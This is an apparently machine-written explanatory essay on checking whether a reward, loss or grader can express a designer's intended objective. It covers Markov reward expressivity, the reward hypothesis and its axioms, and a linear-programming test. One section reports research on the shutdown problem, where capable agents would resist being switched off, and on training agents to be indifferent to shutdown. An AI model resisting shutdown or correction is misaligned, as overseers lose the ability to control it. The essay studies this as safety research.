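# Detecting that a training signal cannot express the intended objective

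## What it means for a training signal to miss an objective

Machine-learning systems learn from a training signal, the number or comparison that training uses to tell better behaviour from worse. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error, the signal is a reward. Elsewhere it may be a loss function, which measures the error that training reduces, or a preference model, which is fitted to people's choices between outputs. It may also be a grader, which is a program, test suite, rubric or second model that scores a language model's answers.

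Designers choose a training signal from a signal class, the set of signals they are willing to use, such as all rewards that depend only on the current state and action. The intended objective is what they want the system to do, whether or not anyone has written it down. An objective is expressible in a signal class when at least one signal in the class ranks behaviour as the objective does. When none does, training still runs, but it pushes the system towards whatever the chosen signal ranks highest. An expressibility check, often called a realizability check in the literature, is a procedure that a designer runs before training to find out whether the objective is expressible.

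### A task with two choices

Even a simple task can be impossible to express with a reward that depends on one step at a time. For example, suppose an agent starts in one state and chooses between two actions, A and B. Either choice takes it to a second state, where it chooses between A and B again and then stops. Its task is to take B in exactly one of the two states. This task adapts an example from *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021), which compares it to the logical function XOR (one or the other, but not both).

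In reinforcement learning, a *state* is the situation the agent is in, and an *action* is what it does there. A *trajectory* is one complete history of states and actions. A *policy* is a rule that sets which action the agent takes in each state, or the probability of each action. The task in this example has four deterministic policies: 1-1, 1-2, 2-1 and 2-2, where the digits give the actions in the first and second states. Only 1-2 and 2-1 are acceptable.

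A *Markov reward* depends only on the current step (the state, the action and perhaps the next state) and not on anything earlier. Here it amounts to four numbers, one for each action in each state. The *return* of a trajectory is the sum of its rewards, with later ones scaled down by a *discount factor* γ between 0 and 1:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

A policy's *value* is the return it earns on average from the starting state.

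The *visitation vector* of a policy lists, for every state and action, the expected discounted number of times the policy takes that action in that state. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the four state-action pairs are ordered as first state with action 1, first state with action 2, second state with action 1, and second state with action 2. Policy 1-2 then has the vector (1, 0, 0, 0.9) and policy 2-1 has (0, 1, 0.9, 0). A policy's value is the sum of its entries, each multiplied by the reward for that pair. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) uses a finer version, called the occupancy measure, with a separate entry for each possible next state.

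The environment and the policy determine the vector, and the designer sets only the rewards. If she raises the reward for an action in one state, she raises it for every policy that takes that action there, including policies she wants to discourage.

### Four failures that look alike

When a trained system does not do what its designer wanted, she often cannot tell why from its behaviour alone. At least four different things may have gone wrong.

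There may be no signal in the class that expresses the objective. The two-state task is one example under Markov rewards. Abel, Precup and colleagues (2021) give a more natural one in a DeepMind post with the same title as the paper, where a robot must go all the way round a grid, either clockwise or anticlockwise. Whether a clockwise move is right depends on which way the robot was already going, and a reward based only on its current position and action cannot take that into account.

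A training signal can also miss the objective when a suitable signal exists but the available data cannot single it out. The reward is then not *identifiable*. In the running example of *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), a designer, Alice, writes a reward that sends a robot to a pot of gold and favours dirt paths. None of the environments she has in mind contains lava, so a reward that penalises lava and one that ignores it produce the same behaviour in all of them, and nothing in her design work distinguishes the two. When the robot is put in an environment with lava, it drives straight through the lava.

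A signal can also be correct and still be useless for learning. In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) asked a small language model to find a path through a star-shaped graph with ten branches of ten nodes each, and rewarded it only for a correct answer. The model never produced one, so every reward was zero, and so was every update to the model. Three methods intended for sparse rewards also failed. When the researchers mixed in smaller graphs, with five branches of five nodes, the model learned the hard task with the same algorithm and the same reward, which had therefore expressed the task from the start. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) describes the same failure in ordinary mathematics training. On some problems every sampled answer is wrong, so a checker that scores answers 0 or 1 returns only zeros and the model learns nothing.

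Finally, a designer may use an unsuitable signal even though a suitable one is available. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) simulated cars merging onto a highway. The true objective included a short average commute, but they deliberately trained on average velocity, although they could have measured commute time in the simulator. Small models let the merging car in, while larger ones stopped it on the ramp, which kept the more numerous highway cars moving fast but left the passengers on the ramp stuck. A signal that stands in for the objective without being equivalent to it is a *proxy*, and Pan and colleagues note that designers usually use one because it is easier to measure or optimise.

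The distinctions matter because each failure needs a different repair. Alice needs environments with lava in them, or a robot that stays uncertain about what she meant. The graph-searching model needed easier examples. The traffic designer needs to swap one formula for another. None of these repairs helps with the two-state task, which needs a wider signal class or a different objective. An expressibility check tests only for this last problem, so training can still fail for the other reasons even when the check passes.

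Fixing one failure can also cause another. A designer whose correct reward is too sparse to learn from may well replace it with a denser proxy that rewards the wrong thing.

*Goal misgeneralization* is a related problem in which a system gets correct feedback throughout training and still learns the wrong goal. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that was rewarded for visiting coloured spheres in the right order and trained alongside an expert that did so. When the researchers replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed the bot and collected one penalty after another. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) gives a similar case, in which an agent rewarded only for collecting a coin learns to run to the end of the level because the two went together in training. The same work reserves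 *goal misspecification*, or failure of "outer alignment", for training objectives that do not capture what people intended. Whether a signal can express the intended objective is a question about misspecification. No check on the signal could have revealed what the sphere-following agent would do, because the signal was correct.

### What counts as expressing a task

"Ranks behaviour as the objective does" can mean several things, and they differ in how much they demand.

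In the least demanding sense, a reward expresses an objective if the policy the designer wants is *optimal*, meaning that no other policy has a higher value. But a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, so a useful definition requires the wanted policy to have a higher value than all the others. A reward can do this even in the two-state task, provided the designer will settle for one of the two acceptable policies. She can give a reward of 1 for action 1 in the first state and for action 2 in the second, and 0 otherwise. With γ at 0.9, policy 1-2 then has a value of 1.9, which is higher than that of any other policy.

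The signal ranks the other three policies wrongly. Policy 1-1 scores 1 and policy 2-2 scores 0.9, though both are unacceptable. Policy 2-1, which does exactly what the task requires, scores 0 and comes last. This would not matter if training always reached the optimum, but it often does not, which is one reason Subramani and colleagues prefer a more demanding sense. If the signal ranks the remaining policies properly, an agent that stops short of the best one still learns something useful. Abel and colleagues make a related point with a textbook grid that contains a goal square and a fire square. "Reach the goal as fast as possible" identifies the best behaviour but does not distinguish walking into the fire from standing still at the start.

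A stronger requirement is that every policy in a *set of acceptable policies* have a higher value than every policy outside it. Abel and colleagues define two versions. In the strict version, all acceptable policies must tie for the highest value. In the looser version, their values may differ, as long as each exceeds the value of every unacceptable policy. The two versions give different results if the two-state task is changed so that the agent must take the second action in *at most* one state, which makes only policy 2-2 unacceptable. A reward of 1 for every first action and 0 for every second gives values of 1.9, 1, 0.9 and 0 to policies 1-1, 1-2, 2-1 and 2-2. These values satisfy the looser version, but no Markov reward satisfies the strict one, which requires the first three policies to have equal values and the fourth a lower value.

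A *policy ordering* is still more demanding. It ranks policies from worse to better, and the values must reproduce that ranking. Abel and colleagues let the designer leave some pairs unranked and consider only policies without randomness. Subramani and colleagues require a complete ranking, with ties allowed, and include policies that choose at random. They consider such a ranking the most sensitive measure available, since a set of acceptable policies records only which policies fall above a cut-off in an ordering.

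In the fourth sense, the objective is a *trajectory ordering*, which ranks individual trajectories of a fixed length. The signal expresses this ordering when it ranks the trajectories the same way by return. This suits tasks where it matters how the agent succeeds. One example from Abel and colleagues is to reach a goal safely within thirty steps or, failing that, a subgoal within twenty.

Trajectory orderings usually come last in such lists, as the most detailed kind of task, but they don't always determine how policies should be ranked. If three trajectories have returns of 3, 2 and 0, a policy with an equal chance of producing the best or the worst has an expected return of 1.5, which is less than the middle trajectory's return. Changing the highest return to 10 keeps the trajectories in the same order but raises the policy's expected return to 5, which is more than the middle trajectory's.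 A signal can therefore rank every trajectory correctly and still rank policies wrongly when chance affects which trajectory occurs.

Whether a signal class can express an objective therefore depends on the sense of "express". "At most one" passes on the looser reading of acceptability but fails on the strict one. "Exactly one" passes if the signal only has to favour one good policy, but fails if it has to favour both. A claim that a check has cleared or rejected an objective is incomplete without the sense that was tested.

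### Two things to compare

A check also needs both the signal class and a statement of the objective that isn't already in the form of a signal from that class. If a designer defines her objective as "whatever maximises this reward", it is expressible by definition, so the check can't detect a mismatch.

Abel and colleagues build this separation into their set-up. Alice first has a task in mind, then looks for a reward that will convey it to Bob, the learning agent. Asking which signal conveys the task makes sense only once the task is specified. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, make the point in terms borrowed from linguistics. Rewards are a notation, and they denote a preference over policies. A reward of 7 means nothing by itself, and doubling every reward changes the numbers but not the preference.

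The independent statement can be a list of acceptable policies, but such lists quickly become unmanageable because ten states with four actions each already allow more than a million deterministic policies. It can also be a set of comparisons or a written document, and *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, 2026) uses both. In its method, language models propose a few measurable features of a task. For setting pandemic lockdowns, these might be the share of people in critical condition, the severity of the restrictions and hospital capacity. Preferences between imagined outcomes then determine the weight of each feature, so the method never has to run the environment. The preferences come either from a hidden "ground-truth" reward or from a language model that has read a specification.

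To judge the result, the researchers ranked 500 trajectories by the learned reward and by the ground-truth reward, then measured how well the two rankings agreed. A degree of agreement is often more useful than a yes or no. But this method uses the ground-truth reward both to rank the trajectories and to train the policy that produced them, and a designer outside the laboratory doesn't have that reward.

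She may have no clear statement of her objective. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) attributes the difficulty of reward design partly to users having only an implicit understanding of what they want. Someone can recognise a good summary, or a considerate driver, without being able to list the acceptable policies. If she does write an objective down but gets it wrong, the check will compare the signal class with the wrong objective.

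### The views and what divides them

Defenders of the reward hypothesis, which Richard Sutton stated in 2004, hold that every goal amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single reward. On this view, an objective that no reward can express probably involves incoherent preferences. A second group thinks expressibility can be computed from a model of the environment and a precise statement of the task. Sceptics reply that designers know the objective mainly through people's behaviour and judgments, and that too many rewards fit this evidence for it to support a test. They include the evidence used in inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from observed behaviour. Others favour specification linting, which checks a written reward, grader or requirement for known kinds of error, either automatically or with a checklist. They expect it to catch most mistakes without determining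 whether a reward can express the objective. Still others think a close proxy is good enough and that its flaws will become apparent during training.

Some of this disagreement is about whether people can state what they want fully enough to test a signal against it before they have seen a system try. Some of it is about the signal class, which a designer can sometimes enlarge when a check fails, though this usually makes training harder. The rest is about how large a gap between proxy and objective is tolerable as systems get better at optimising, and whether anyone will notice that gap in time.

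## The view that reward can express any coherent goal

The reward hypothesis holds that maximising the expected sum of a single reward covers "all of what we mean by goals and purposes", in the words of Richard Sutton, one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) combine it with John McCarthy's definition of intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. If both men were right, solving reinforcement learning would be enough to build AI. Checking whether a training signal can express the objective would also reveal little, because a failure would only mean that the designer's goal was incoherent or that her class of signals was too narrow.

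### The case for the hypothesis

A designer who knows which action she wants in every state can give the agent a reward of 1 whenever it takes that action and 0 otherwise. The policy she wants then earns 1 at every step, the most any policy can earn, and a policy that departs from it in any state it reaches earns less. This works in every finite environment. The reward that gave policy 1-2 a value of 1.9 in the two-state task was built the same way.

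Other policies may be optimal too, if they differ from the wanted policy only in states that the agent never reaches. Bowling and colleagues discuss a two-state environment where the agent stays in the left state for good if it takes action 2 there. No reward can then separate two policies that both take action 2 in the left state but differ in the right state. They see no real loss in failing to separate these policies, which produce the same histories. The recipe's worse weakness is that it helps only a designer who already knows what the agent should do in every state, and who could therefore program the policy without using a reward.

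A better argument starts from preferences over outcomes. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern listed four conditions, or axioms, on preferences between gambles. Anyone whose preferences meet all four has a *utility function* u, which gives each outcome a number such that the better gamble always has the higher expected utility. If the outcomes are histories, a reward follows immediately. When step t comes after history h, the designer pays the agent whatever utility the step has added:

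r(t; h) = u(h·t) − u(h)

Here h·t is the history h with t added at the end. The rewards over a history sum to the final utility minus the starting utility, because the intermediate terms cancel. Ranking histories, and gambles over them, by total reward therefore gives the designer's own ranking. In the two-state task, the designer can set u to 1 for histories in which both choices are complete and exactly one is action 2, and to 0 for all others. The agent then gets 0 for its first step and 1 for its second if the two actions differ.

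That reward is not Markov, because it depends on the first action as well as the second. In general, computing such a reward requires remembering everything that has happened, and Bowling and colleagues point out that a bounded agent or observer may not be able to compute it.

The concern that reward cannot express some goals is less serious for language models. In much of their training, a grader reads a whole response and gives it one score at the end. The score can depend on anything in the response, such as whether the last paragraph contradicts the first, so it can express a task like "do exactly one of these two things".

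Discounting can still make a reward express a different goal from the intended one. *ProCredit* (2026) describes a "length tax" on successful work by multi-turn agents. An extra turn that changes nothing still delays the final reward, which lowers its discounted value. At a discount factor of 0.95 per turn, a success worth 1 is worth about 0.60 from ten turns away and 0.36 from twenty. Discounting shortened the agents' trajectories at all three levels of task difficulty. A designer who cares only about success therefore also trains for brevity, even though her grader doesn't measure length.

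### The Markov reward theorem

Bowling and colleagues worked out what other conditions a goal must satisfy before a Markov reward can express it. They treat a goal as a preference between *prospects*, which are probability distributions over finite histories, without reference to any particular environment. One policy is at least as good as another if the designer finds its prospect at least as good at every history length beyond some point. The discount factor may vary between 0 and 1 from step to step, so a single theorem covers discounted, episodic and average-reward problems.

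The first four axioms are von Neumann and Morgenstern's. For any prospects P, Q and S:

- *Completeness*: P is at least as good as Q, or Q is at least as good as P. Both can be true, which is indifference, but the designer can't decline to compare them.
- *Transitivity*: if P is at least as good as Q, and Q at least as good as S, then P is at least as good as S.
- *Independence*: P is at least as good as Q exactly when a coin toss between P and S is at least as good as the same toss between Q and S, however biased the coin.
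- *Continuity*: if P is at least as good as Q, and Q at least as good as S, then some mixture of P and S is exactly as good as Q.

The fifth axiom, *temporal γ-indifference*, is new. Write t·P for the prospect in which step t happens first and P follows. Each step t must have a discount γ(t) such that, for all P and Q,

[1/(1 + γ(t))] (t·P) + [γ(t)/(1 + γ(t))] Q ~ [1/(1 + γ(t))] (t·Q) + [γ(t)/(1 + γ(t))] P

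The fractions are probabilities and "~" means that the designer is indifferent. The formula is awkward because it compares the sizes of two preferences using nothing but gambles. In terms of utility it is simpler:

u(t·P) − u(t·Q) = γ(t) [u(P) − u(Q)]

Putting step t in front of two prospects multiplies the gap between them by γ(t), which depends only on t. For example, if γ(t) is 1 and two histories are equally likely, the designer doesn't mind which one t delays, even if she much prefers one history to the other.

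The reward now takes only a few lines to derive. Set the utility of the empty history to 0, and let r(t) be the utility of step t on its own. If P is some history h and Q is the empty history, the equation becomes

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

This is the usual discounted return, except that the discount can change from step to step. Bowling and colleagues also prove the converse, so a preference satisfies all five axioms if and only if a Markov reward and a discount of this kind represent it. The reward is unique up to multiplication by a positive number. They also released a version of the theorem in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer checks step by step.

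The mathematics is settled, and people now argue about whether goals satisfy the axioms. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) accepts the theorem and uses it to distinguish a different kind of goal-directedness. On this account, an organism's terminal goal is to survive long enough to replicate, and instrumental goals such as regulating its temperature serve that end. The paper argues that the hypothesis faces separate problems for terminal and instrumental goals.

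Bowling and colleagues also provide an algorithm that builds the reward. The designer ranks the empty history, every single step, and every step taken twice in a row. A search then sets the utility of each by finding the mixture of the best and the worst that she considers equally good. The reward r(t) for a step t is its utility, u(t). Taking t twice is worth r(t)(1 + γ(t)), so the discount γ(t) is u(t·t)/u(t) − 1. This formula is undefined when the reward is zero, so such a step would need some other comparison. The running time grows only slightly faster than the number of possible steps.

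The algorithm assumes that the axioms hold and doesn't check whether a reward can express the goal. In the two-state task, any reward it produced would be wrong. The designer would have to rank impossible histories that visit the first state twice, and would never have to rank action 1 followed by action 2, which is one of the two sequences the task asks for.

### Looking for a choice that breaks an axiom

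A designer can use the axioms as a test by looking for a single choice that violates one of them. One violation shows that no Markov reward can express the preference as a whole.

In the two-state task, let P be action 2 in the second state and Q be action 1 there. P is better than Q if the agent took action 1 in the first state, and worse if it took action 2. Since γ is never negative, the fifth axiom would require u(P) − u(Q) to be positive in the first case and negative in the second. So no Markov reward expresses the task, and comparing four histories is enough to show this. Bowling and colleagues also trace the failure to the fifth axiom.

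The designer can apply a version of this test without algebra by asking whether anything that has already happened could reverse her preference about what should happen next. The task of going all the way round a grid in either direction fails, because which way she wants the robot to go next depends on which way it has been going. Mehran Shakerinava and Siamak Ravanbakhsh proposed a similar "memoryless" axiom in 2022, and Bowling and colleagues show that, given the first four axioms, it is equivalent to their own if discounts may exceed 1.

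The test is much better at rejecting goals than at confirming that a reward can express them. There are infinitely many prospects, so a designer who has tried fifty choices without finding a violation may have missed one. A violation can also be irrelevant, because the axioms cover every conceivable gamble and the violation may involve one that the agent's environment never offers. If the environment is known, the designer can use a linear program to check whether any reward expresses the goal there.

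The designer may also answer badly. Daniel Kahneman, Amos Tversky and others showed that people's choices depart from the rational model in systematic ways. Bowling and colleagues reply that expressing a goal is different from how people behave when pursuing it. This defends the theorem but helps the designer less, because she learns about her goal by making choices. When two of her answers conflict, she has to decide whether the conflict reflects her goal or a mistake.

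### Adding memory to the state

Defenders of the hypothesis usually answer failures of the fifth axiom by enlarging the state. In the two-state task, one extra bit recording the first action is enough. It splits the second state into "second, after action 1" and "second, after action 2", and the designer rewards action 2 in the former and action 1 in the latter. With γ at 0.9, policies 1-2 and 2-1 both have a value of 0.9 and the other two have a value of 0. This reward meets even the strict standard for a set of acceptable policies.

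The extra bit can be available only to the designer. Bowling and colleagues let the reward depend on the designer's observations, which may include things the agent can't see, and they mention the *reward bundle*, a finite-state machine that tracks the information the reward depends on. An agent can follow policy 1-2 without remembering anything, but in tasks where the right action depends on the past, the agent needs the memory too.

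If the state contains the entire history, the fifth axiom no longer excludes anything, and a goal has to satisfy only the older four. The hypothesis could then be criticized as too easy to defend, since redefining the state removes any counterexample about history. Whether redefining the state is useful in practice depends largely on how much memory the goal requires, which varies enormously between goals.

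Suppose an agent chooses between two actions at each of thirty steps. If its task is to take action 2 exactly once, it only needs to remember whether it has taken action 2 never, once or more than once. If its last fifteen actions must repeat its first fifteen, it has to distinguish 32,768 possible first halves. A designer who can't tell which kind of goal she has could have the agent remember its whole history, but by the end there are more than a billion possible histories. Each additional memory value also adds situations that the agent has to learn about, so it meets each one less often.

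Haskell (2026), in *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes*, shows how to find the smallest sufficient memory for a broad class of preferences over a fixed number of periods. Two histories can share a memory value if they end in the same physical state, if the decision maker is indifferent between them under every plan that could follow, and if this remains true after any further step. Haskell proves that no coarser memory is sufficient. His framework allows more general ways of combining present and future than adding up rewards, so the result is not automatically a reward function. The procedure also requires complete preferences as input, including comparisons between the same plan after a traumatic history and after a happy one, and a designer who could supply these would already know most of what she needed to learn about her goal.

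In practice, people guess what memory to add to the state, and a small amount often works. Abel and Ho cite work on goals of the form "keep this total within a given range", where the state includes a running total. A language model's state is the text so far, so it usually contains the history already. Within a single response, almost no memory has to be added, but it is still hard to write a grader that uses the history correctly.

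### When no penalty is large enough

More memory does not obviously help a goal that breaks continuity. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025) consider a designer for whom one outcome is so bad that any chance of it makes a prospect worse than every safe one, a condition they call Safety First. Suppose she prefers safe prospect P to safe prospect Q, and Q to the disaster. Continuity requires some mixture of P and the disaster that she considers exactly as good as Q. No such mixture exists, because any chance of disaster makes the mixture worse than Q, and with no chance of disaster it is simply P, which she prefers to Q.

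A large penalty doesn't reproduce this preference. Suppose P has a utility of 1, Q has a utility of 0 and the disaster has a utility of −K. A gamble that yields the disaster with probability ε and P otherwise has a higher expected utility than Q whenever ε is below 1/(K + 1). If K is a million, the agent will accept a chance of disaster just under one in a million for a modest gain. Raising K lowers this threshold, but it stays above zero for any finite K.

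The mathematician Melvin Hausner showed in 1954 that preferences that satisfy the other three von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms still have a utility function, but its values are lists of numbers. The lists are ranked in *lexicographic* order, like words in a dictionary, so the second entries matter only when the first are equal. Hausner's theorem doesn't give the length of the lists, but Shakerinava and colleagues show that Safety First, together with continuity among the safe outcomes, needs exactly two numbers. The first amounts to the probability of staying safe and the second to the ordinary expected reward. In their example, an agent gives up a high reward when the route to it is riskier, and takes the higher reward when both routes carry the same risk.

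This is an exception to the claim that one number is always enough, but few designers may need it. Shakerinava and colleagues say that lexicographic objectives suit only cases where nothing can compensate for a loss on the first priority, and that these may be uncommon. Taken literally, Safety First would have a delivery robot abandon all its deliveries to reduce the risk of a fatal accident by one part in a trillion. A designer who finds that absurd would accept some small risk in exchange for the deliveries, so a large enough finite penalty expresses what she wants.

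They also concede that a scalar reward may suffice when the environment is known and fixed. The number of deterministic policies is then finite, so there is a smallest nonzero difference in risk between policies. If that difference is 0.001 and the policies' ordinary returns never differ by more than 10, any penalty above 10,000 ranks these policies correctly. But the designer has to know both figures, and a penalty that is large enough in one environment may be too small in the next. Most of the usual theory also holds without continuity. With suitable discounting, a finite environment with lexicographic rewards still has a deterministic policy that is optimal from every state, which is not generally true when the designer imposes constraints instead.

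### A deliberate gap in preference

The completeness axiom has had critics since at least 1962, when the economist Robert Aumann developed a utility theory without it. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) argues that a designer who writes down a Markov reward forces her goal to obey all five axioms, even if they don't suit it. She may have no common scale for happiness and justice, or for a walk on the beach and breakfast, but the reward will contain one anyway. A defender can answer that the agent has to choose somehow, so the designer may as well decide in advance, but this answer fails if she wants to leave some outcomes unranked.

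Elliott Thornley, a philosopher at MIT, wants agents with incomplete preferences because of the *shutdown problem*, the problem of training capable agents that won't resist being switched off. According to *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), Thornley has shown that under fairly ordinary assumptions about rational choice, agents will prevent shutdown if they think they can do more good by staying on, as many plausibly would. Theorems of this kind assume complete preferences, so Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, propose to avoid the conclusion by training agents without them. The agent should have preferences between trajectories of the same length but none between trajectories of different lengths. They define preference by behaviour, so an agent prefers X to Y if it always chooses X, and lacks a preference if it chooses between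 them at random.

No utility function can represent such an agent's preferences. Suppose it prefers one short trajectory to another but has no preference between either of them and some long trajectory. If having no preference meant equal utility, all three trajectories would have the same utility, which contradicts the agent's preference between the short ones. An ordinary reward can't express this lack of preference, because it gives every trajectory a return and any two returns can be compared. A designer could give a short and a long trajectory equal returns, but even the smallest improvement to either would break the tie.

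Thornley and colleagues nevertheless train the agent with a scalar reward. It plays a series of short episodes in the same small grid, where it collects coins and can press a button that delays shutdown. In episode i, a coin of value c earns

λ^(N − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

Here λ is 0.9, N is the number of earlier episodes in the series in which the agent chose the same trajectory length, k is the number of available lengths, and m is the most the agent could have collected at that length. With two lengths, an agent that chose the long trajectory in the first episode earns about 5% less than the base amount if it chooses long again and about 5% more if it switches. The agent can't alternate because it can't tell which episode it is in. Thornley and colleagues prove that it does best by choosing each length with equal probability and collecting as much as possible at each.

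In the experiment, agents with an ordinary reward pressed the button almost every time, while agents with the new reward pressed it about half the time. On a randomness score with a maximum of 1, the ordinary agents averaged 0.20 and the new agents 0.99. The new agents were only slightly less useful, collecting an average of 0.90 of the available coins against 0.94 for the ordinary agents. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, extended the method to neural-network agents and language models. They then tested the language models in an unfamiliar setting, where a model could give something up to influence when shutdown happened. According to their LessWrong summary, *Towards shutdownable agents*, training cut the average probability of doing so by about half in both models tested. Qwen's fell from 0.62 to 0.30, and Llama's fell from 0.42 to 0.23.

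The usual argument for completeness is that an agent with incomplete preferences can be exploited. An agent that lacks a preference between X and Y might trade a slightly improved X for Y, then trade Y for the original X, and end up worse off than it started. It can avoid this by refusing any option worse than one it has already given up, but this requires remembering what it gave up. Thornley (2025) argues in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* that, under further conditions, these agents maximise expected utility while ignoring how likely each trajectory length is, which would leave them useful and give them no reason to give anything up to delay shutdown.

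Whether this refutes the reward hypothesis depends on whether one history means a single episode or the whole series. Within a single episode, no reward represents the agent's preferences, and they are hard to dismiss as incoherent because there is a good reason for the gap. Over the whole series, the agent maximises the expected sum of a scalar, as Sutton proposed, because the designer has enlarged the state again, this time by adding a count of earlier choices. The theorem still holds, but a designer who tested only rewards defined within one episode would correctly conclude that none of them expresses her goal, and could miss the reward over the whole series that does train it.

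There is a similar way around the independence axiom. The axiom implies that if two options are equally good, a coin toss between them is equally good too, so an agent should never strictly prefer to randomise. Yet many training methods add a bonus for randomness. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026) applies the standard axioms only to chance events in the environment, not to the agent's own randomising. Under that restriction, the bonus follows from the axioms.

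Thornley's reward does not need very precise tuning. A designer will rarely know m, the most that an agent could earn at each length, but the randomness score stayed above 0.5 when the researchers stopped dividing by m and made one coin worth anything from a tenth to ten times the other. The memory requirement is more awkward. Enlarging the state usually gives the agent more information about its past, but this reward depends on a record that the agent must not have. An agent that could count its episodes would earn more by following a fixed schedule of long and short trajectories, and would have no reason to choose at random.

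## The view that expressibility can be computed before training

Enlarging the state can make almost any goal expressible, but a designer whose environment has fixed states needs to know whether a Markov reward exists for her task. Abel and colleagues proved in 2021 that a program can determine this if the environment is finite. Its inputs are a model of the environment and a task, specified as a set of acceptable policies, a policy ordering or a trajectory ordering. The program returns a reward that expresses the task or reports that none exists. It runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size. Abel and colleagues also proved that each of the three kinds of task includes some that no Markov reward expresses.

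The method works because a policy's value is its visitation vector multiplied by the reward vector, so every requirement is for one weighted sum of the unknown rewards to equal or exceed another. *Linear programming* is the standard technique for finding rewards that meet all such requirements, or for showing that none exist.

### A proof that the two-state task fails

In the original version of the two-state task, the agent alternates between the two states forever, whatever actions it takes, instead of stopping after two choices. It must take action 2 in exactly one state. With γ at 0.9, its visits to the first state have a total weight of 1 + 0.9² + 0.9⁴ + … = 1/0.19, or about 5.26, and its visits to the second have a total weight of 0.9/0.19, or about 4.74.

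Let a and b be the rewards for actions 1 and 2 in the first state, and c and d the rewards for actions 1 and 2 in the second. The four policies then have these values:

| Policy | Acceptable? | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 1-1 | No | 5.26a + 4.74c |
| 1-2 | Yes | 5.26a + 4.74d |
| 2-1 | Yes | 5.26b + 4.74c |
| 2-2 | No | 5.26b + 4.74d |

The values of the two acceptable policies add up to 5.26(a + b) + 4.74(c + d), and so do the values of the two unacceptable ones. If each acceptable policy had a higher value than each unacceptable one, the first total would be larger than the second. So no choice of a, b, c and d works, on either the strict or the looser reading of acceptability.

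The proof doesn't depend on the size of the two weights, so no reward can express the task at any discount factor. The same is true of the version that stops after two choices, where the weights are 1 and 0.9. Abel and colleagues add that changing where the actions lead doesn't help. The task breaks the fifth axiom of the Markov reward theorem, but a designer can use this proof to find the failure without considering any gambles.

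The equal totals also limit how a reward can rank the four policies. The best and worst policies must come from the same pair, which leaves 8 of the 24 strict rankings. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) reports a similar count, made by computer, in which half of the strict rankings are expressible in a two-state environment where the agent's action determines its next state. One of them, from worst to best, is 1-1, 1-2, 2-2, 2-1, which no reward can express when the agent alternates. Whether a reward can express a ranking therefore depends on the environment as well as the ranking.

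### How the algorithm works

For a set of acceptable policies, on the strict reading, the algorithm has five steps:

1. Compute the visitation vector of every acceptable policy.
2. List the *fringe*, which is every unacceptable policy that differs from some acceptable policy in exactly one state, and compute the visitation vectors of these policies too.
3. Require all the acceptable policies to have the same value.
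4. Require that value to exceed the value of every fringe policy by at least a margin ε.
5. Find the rewards that make ε as large as possible. If the largest ε is above zero, return those rewards. Otherwise, report that no reward exists.

The margin rules out a reward of zero everywhere. The rewards also need bounds, such as −1 and 1, because doubling every reward doubles the margin.

For example, suppose 1-1 is the only acceptable policy in the two-state environment. The fringe consists of 2-1 and 1-2, so step 4 requires both 5.26(a − b) and 4.74(c − d) to be at least ε. With rewards between −1 and 1, the largest margin is about 9.5, which is achieved by a reward of 1 for action 1 and −1 for action 2. Policy 2-2 appears in none of the constraints, but its value is still only −10, compared with 10 for 1-1.

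If 1-2 and 2-1 are the acceptable policies instead, the fringe consists of 1-1 and 2-2. Each of these must fall short of the acceptable policies by ε, but the two pairs have equal totals. The largest possible ε is therefore zero, so the algorithm reports a failure.

The algorithm can ignore policies beyond the fringe because the policy improvement theorem implies that a chain of single-action changes leads from any policy to any optimal policy without lowering the value at any step. Suppose a reward gives every acceptable policy a higher value than every fringe policy. A chain that starts at an acceptable policy can't leave the acceptable set, because the first policy outside would be on the fringe and have a lower value. So every optimal policy is acceptable. A chain that starts at an unacceptable policy must therefore enter the acceptable set, and the last policy before it does so is on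 the fringe. Since values never fall along the chain, the starting policy has a value no higher than that fringe policy's, and so lower than every acceptable policy's.

This argument also provides a test that needs no arithmetic. If a reward can express a set of acceptable policies, it must be possible to get from any one of them to any other by changing the action in one state at a time without leaving the set. The two-state task fails this test because policies 1-2 and 2-1 differ in both states and the policies between them are unacceptable. "Always move in the same direction" also fails on a grid, because its four acceptable policies differ in every square.

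*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) gives a similar test for the strict reading that also covers policies that choose at random. Some reward makes exactly the acceptable policies optimal if and only if the designer can list allowed actions for each state so that the acceptable policies are those that take only listed actions. What the agent picks in one state can't restrict what it may pick in another. If such lists exist, the designer can use a reward of 0 for any listed action and −1 for any other. With four states and three actions, each state has seven possible lists, so there are 7⁴ or 2,401 combinations, compared with more than 10²⁴ sets of deterministic policies in the same environment.

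### Counting the constraints

An environment with four states and three actions has 81 (3⁴) deterministic policies, and the designer sets 12 rewards. Each policy has eight neighbours, because a neighbour differs in one of four states and takes one of two other actions there. If one policy is acceptable, using the fringe reduces the number of inequalities from 80 to 8. If two policies are acceptable and differ in one state, the fringe has 13 members, and the strict reading needs one equality and 13 inequalities. The looser reading drops the equality and compares both acceptable policies with each fringe policy, which requires 26 inequalities.

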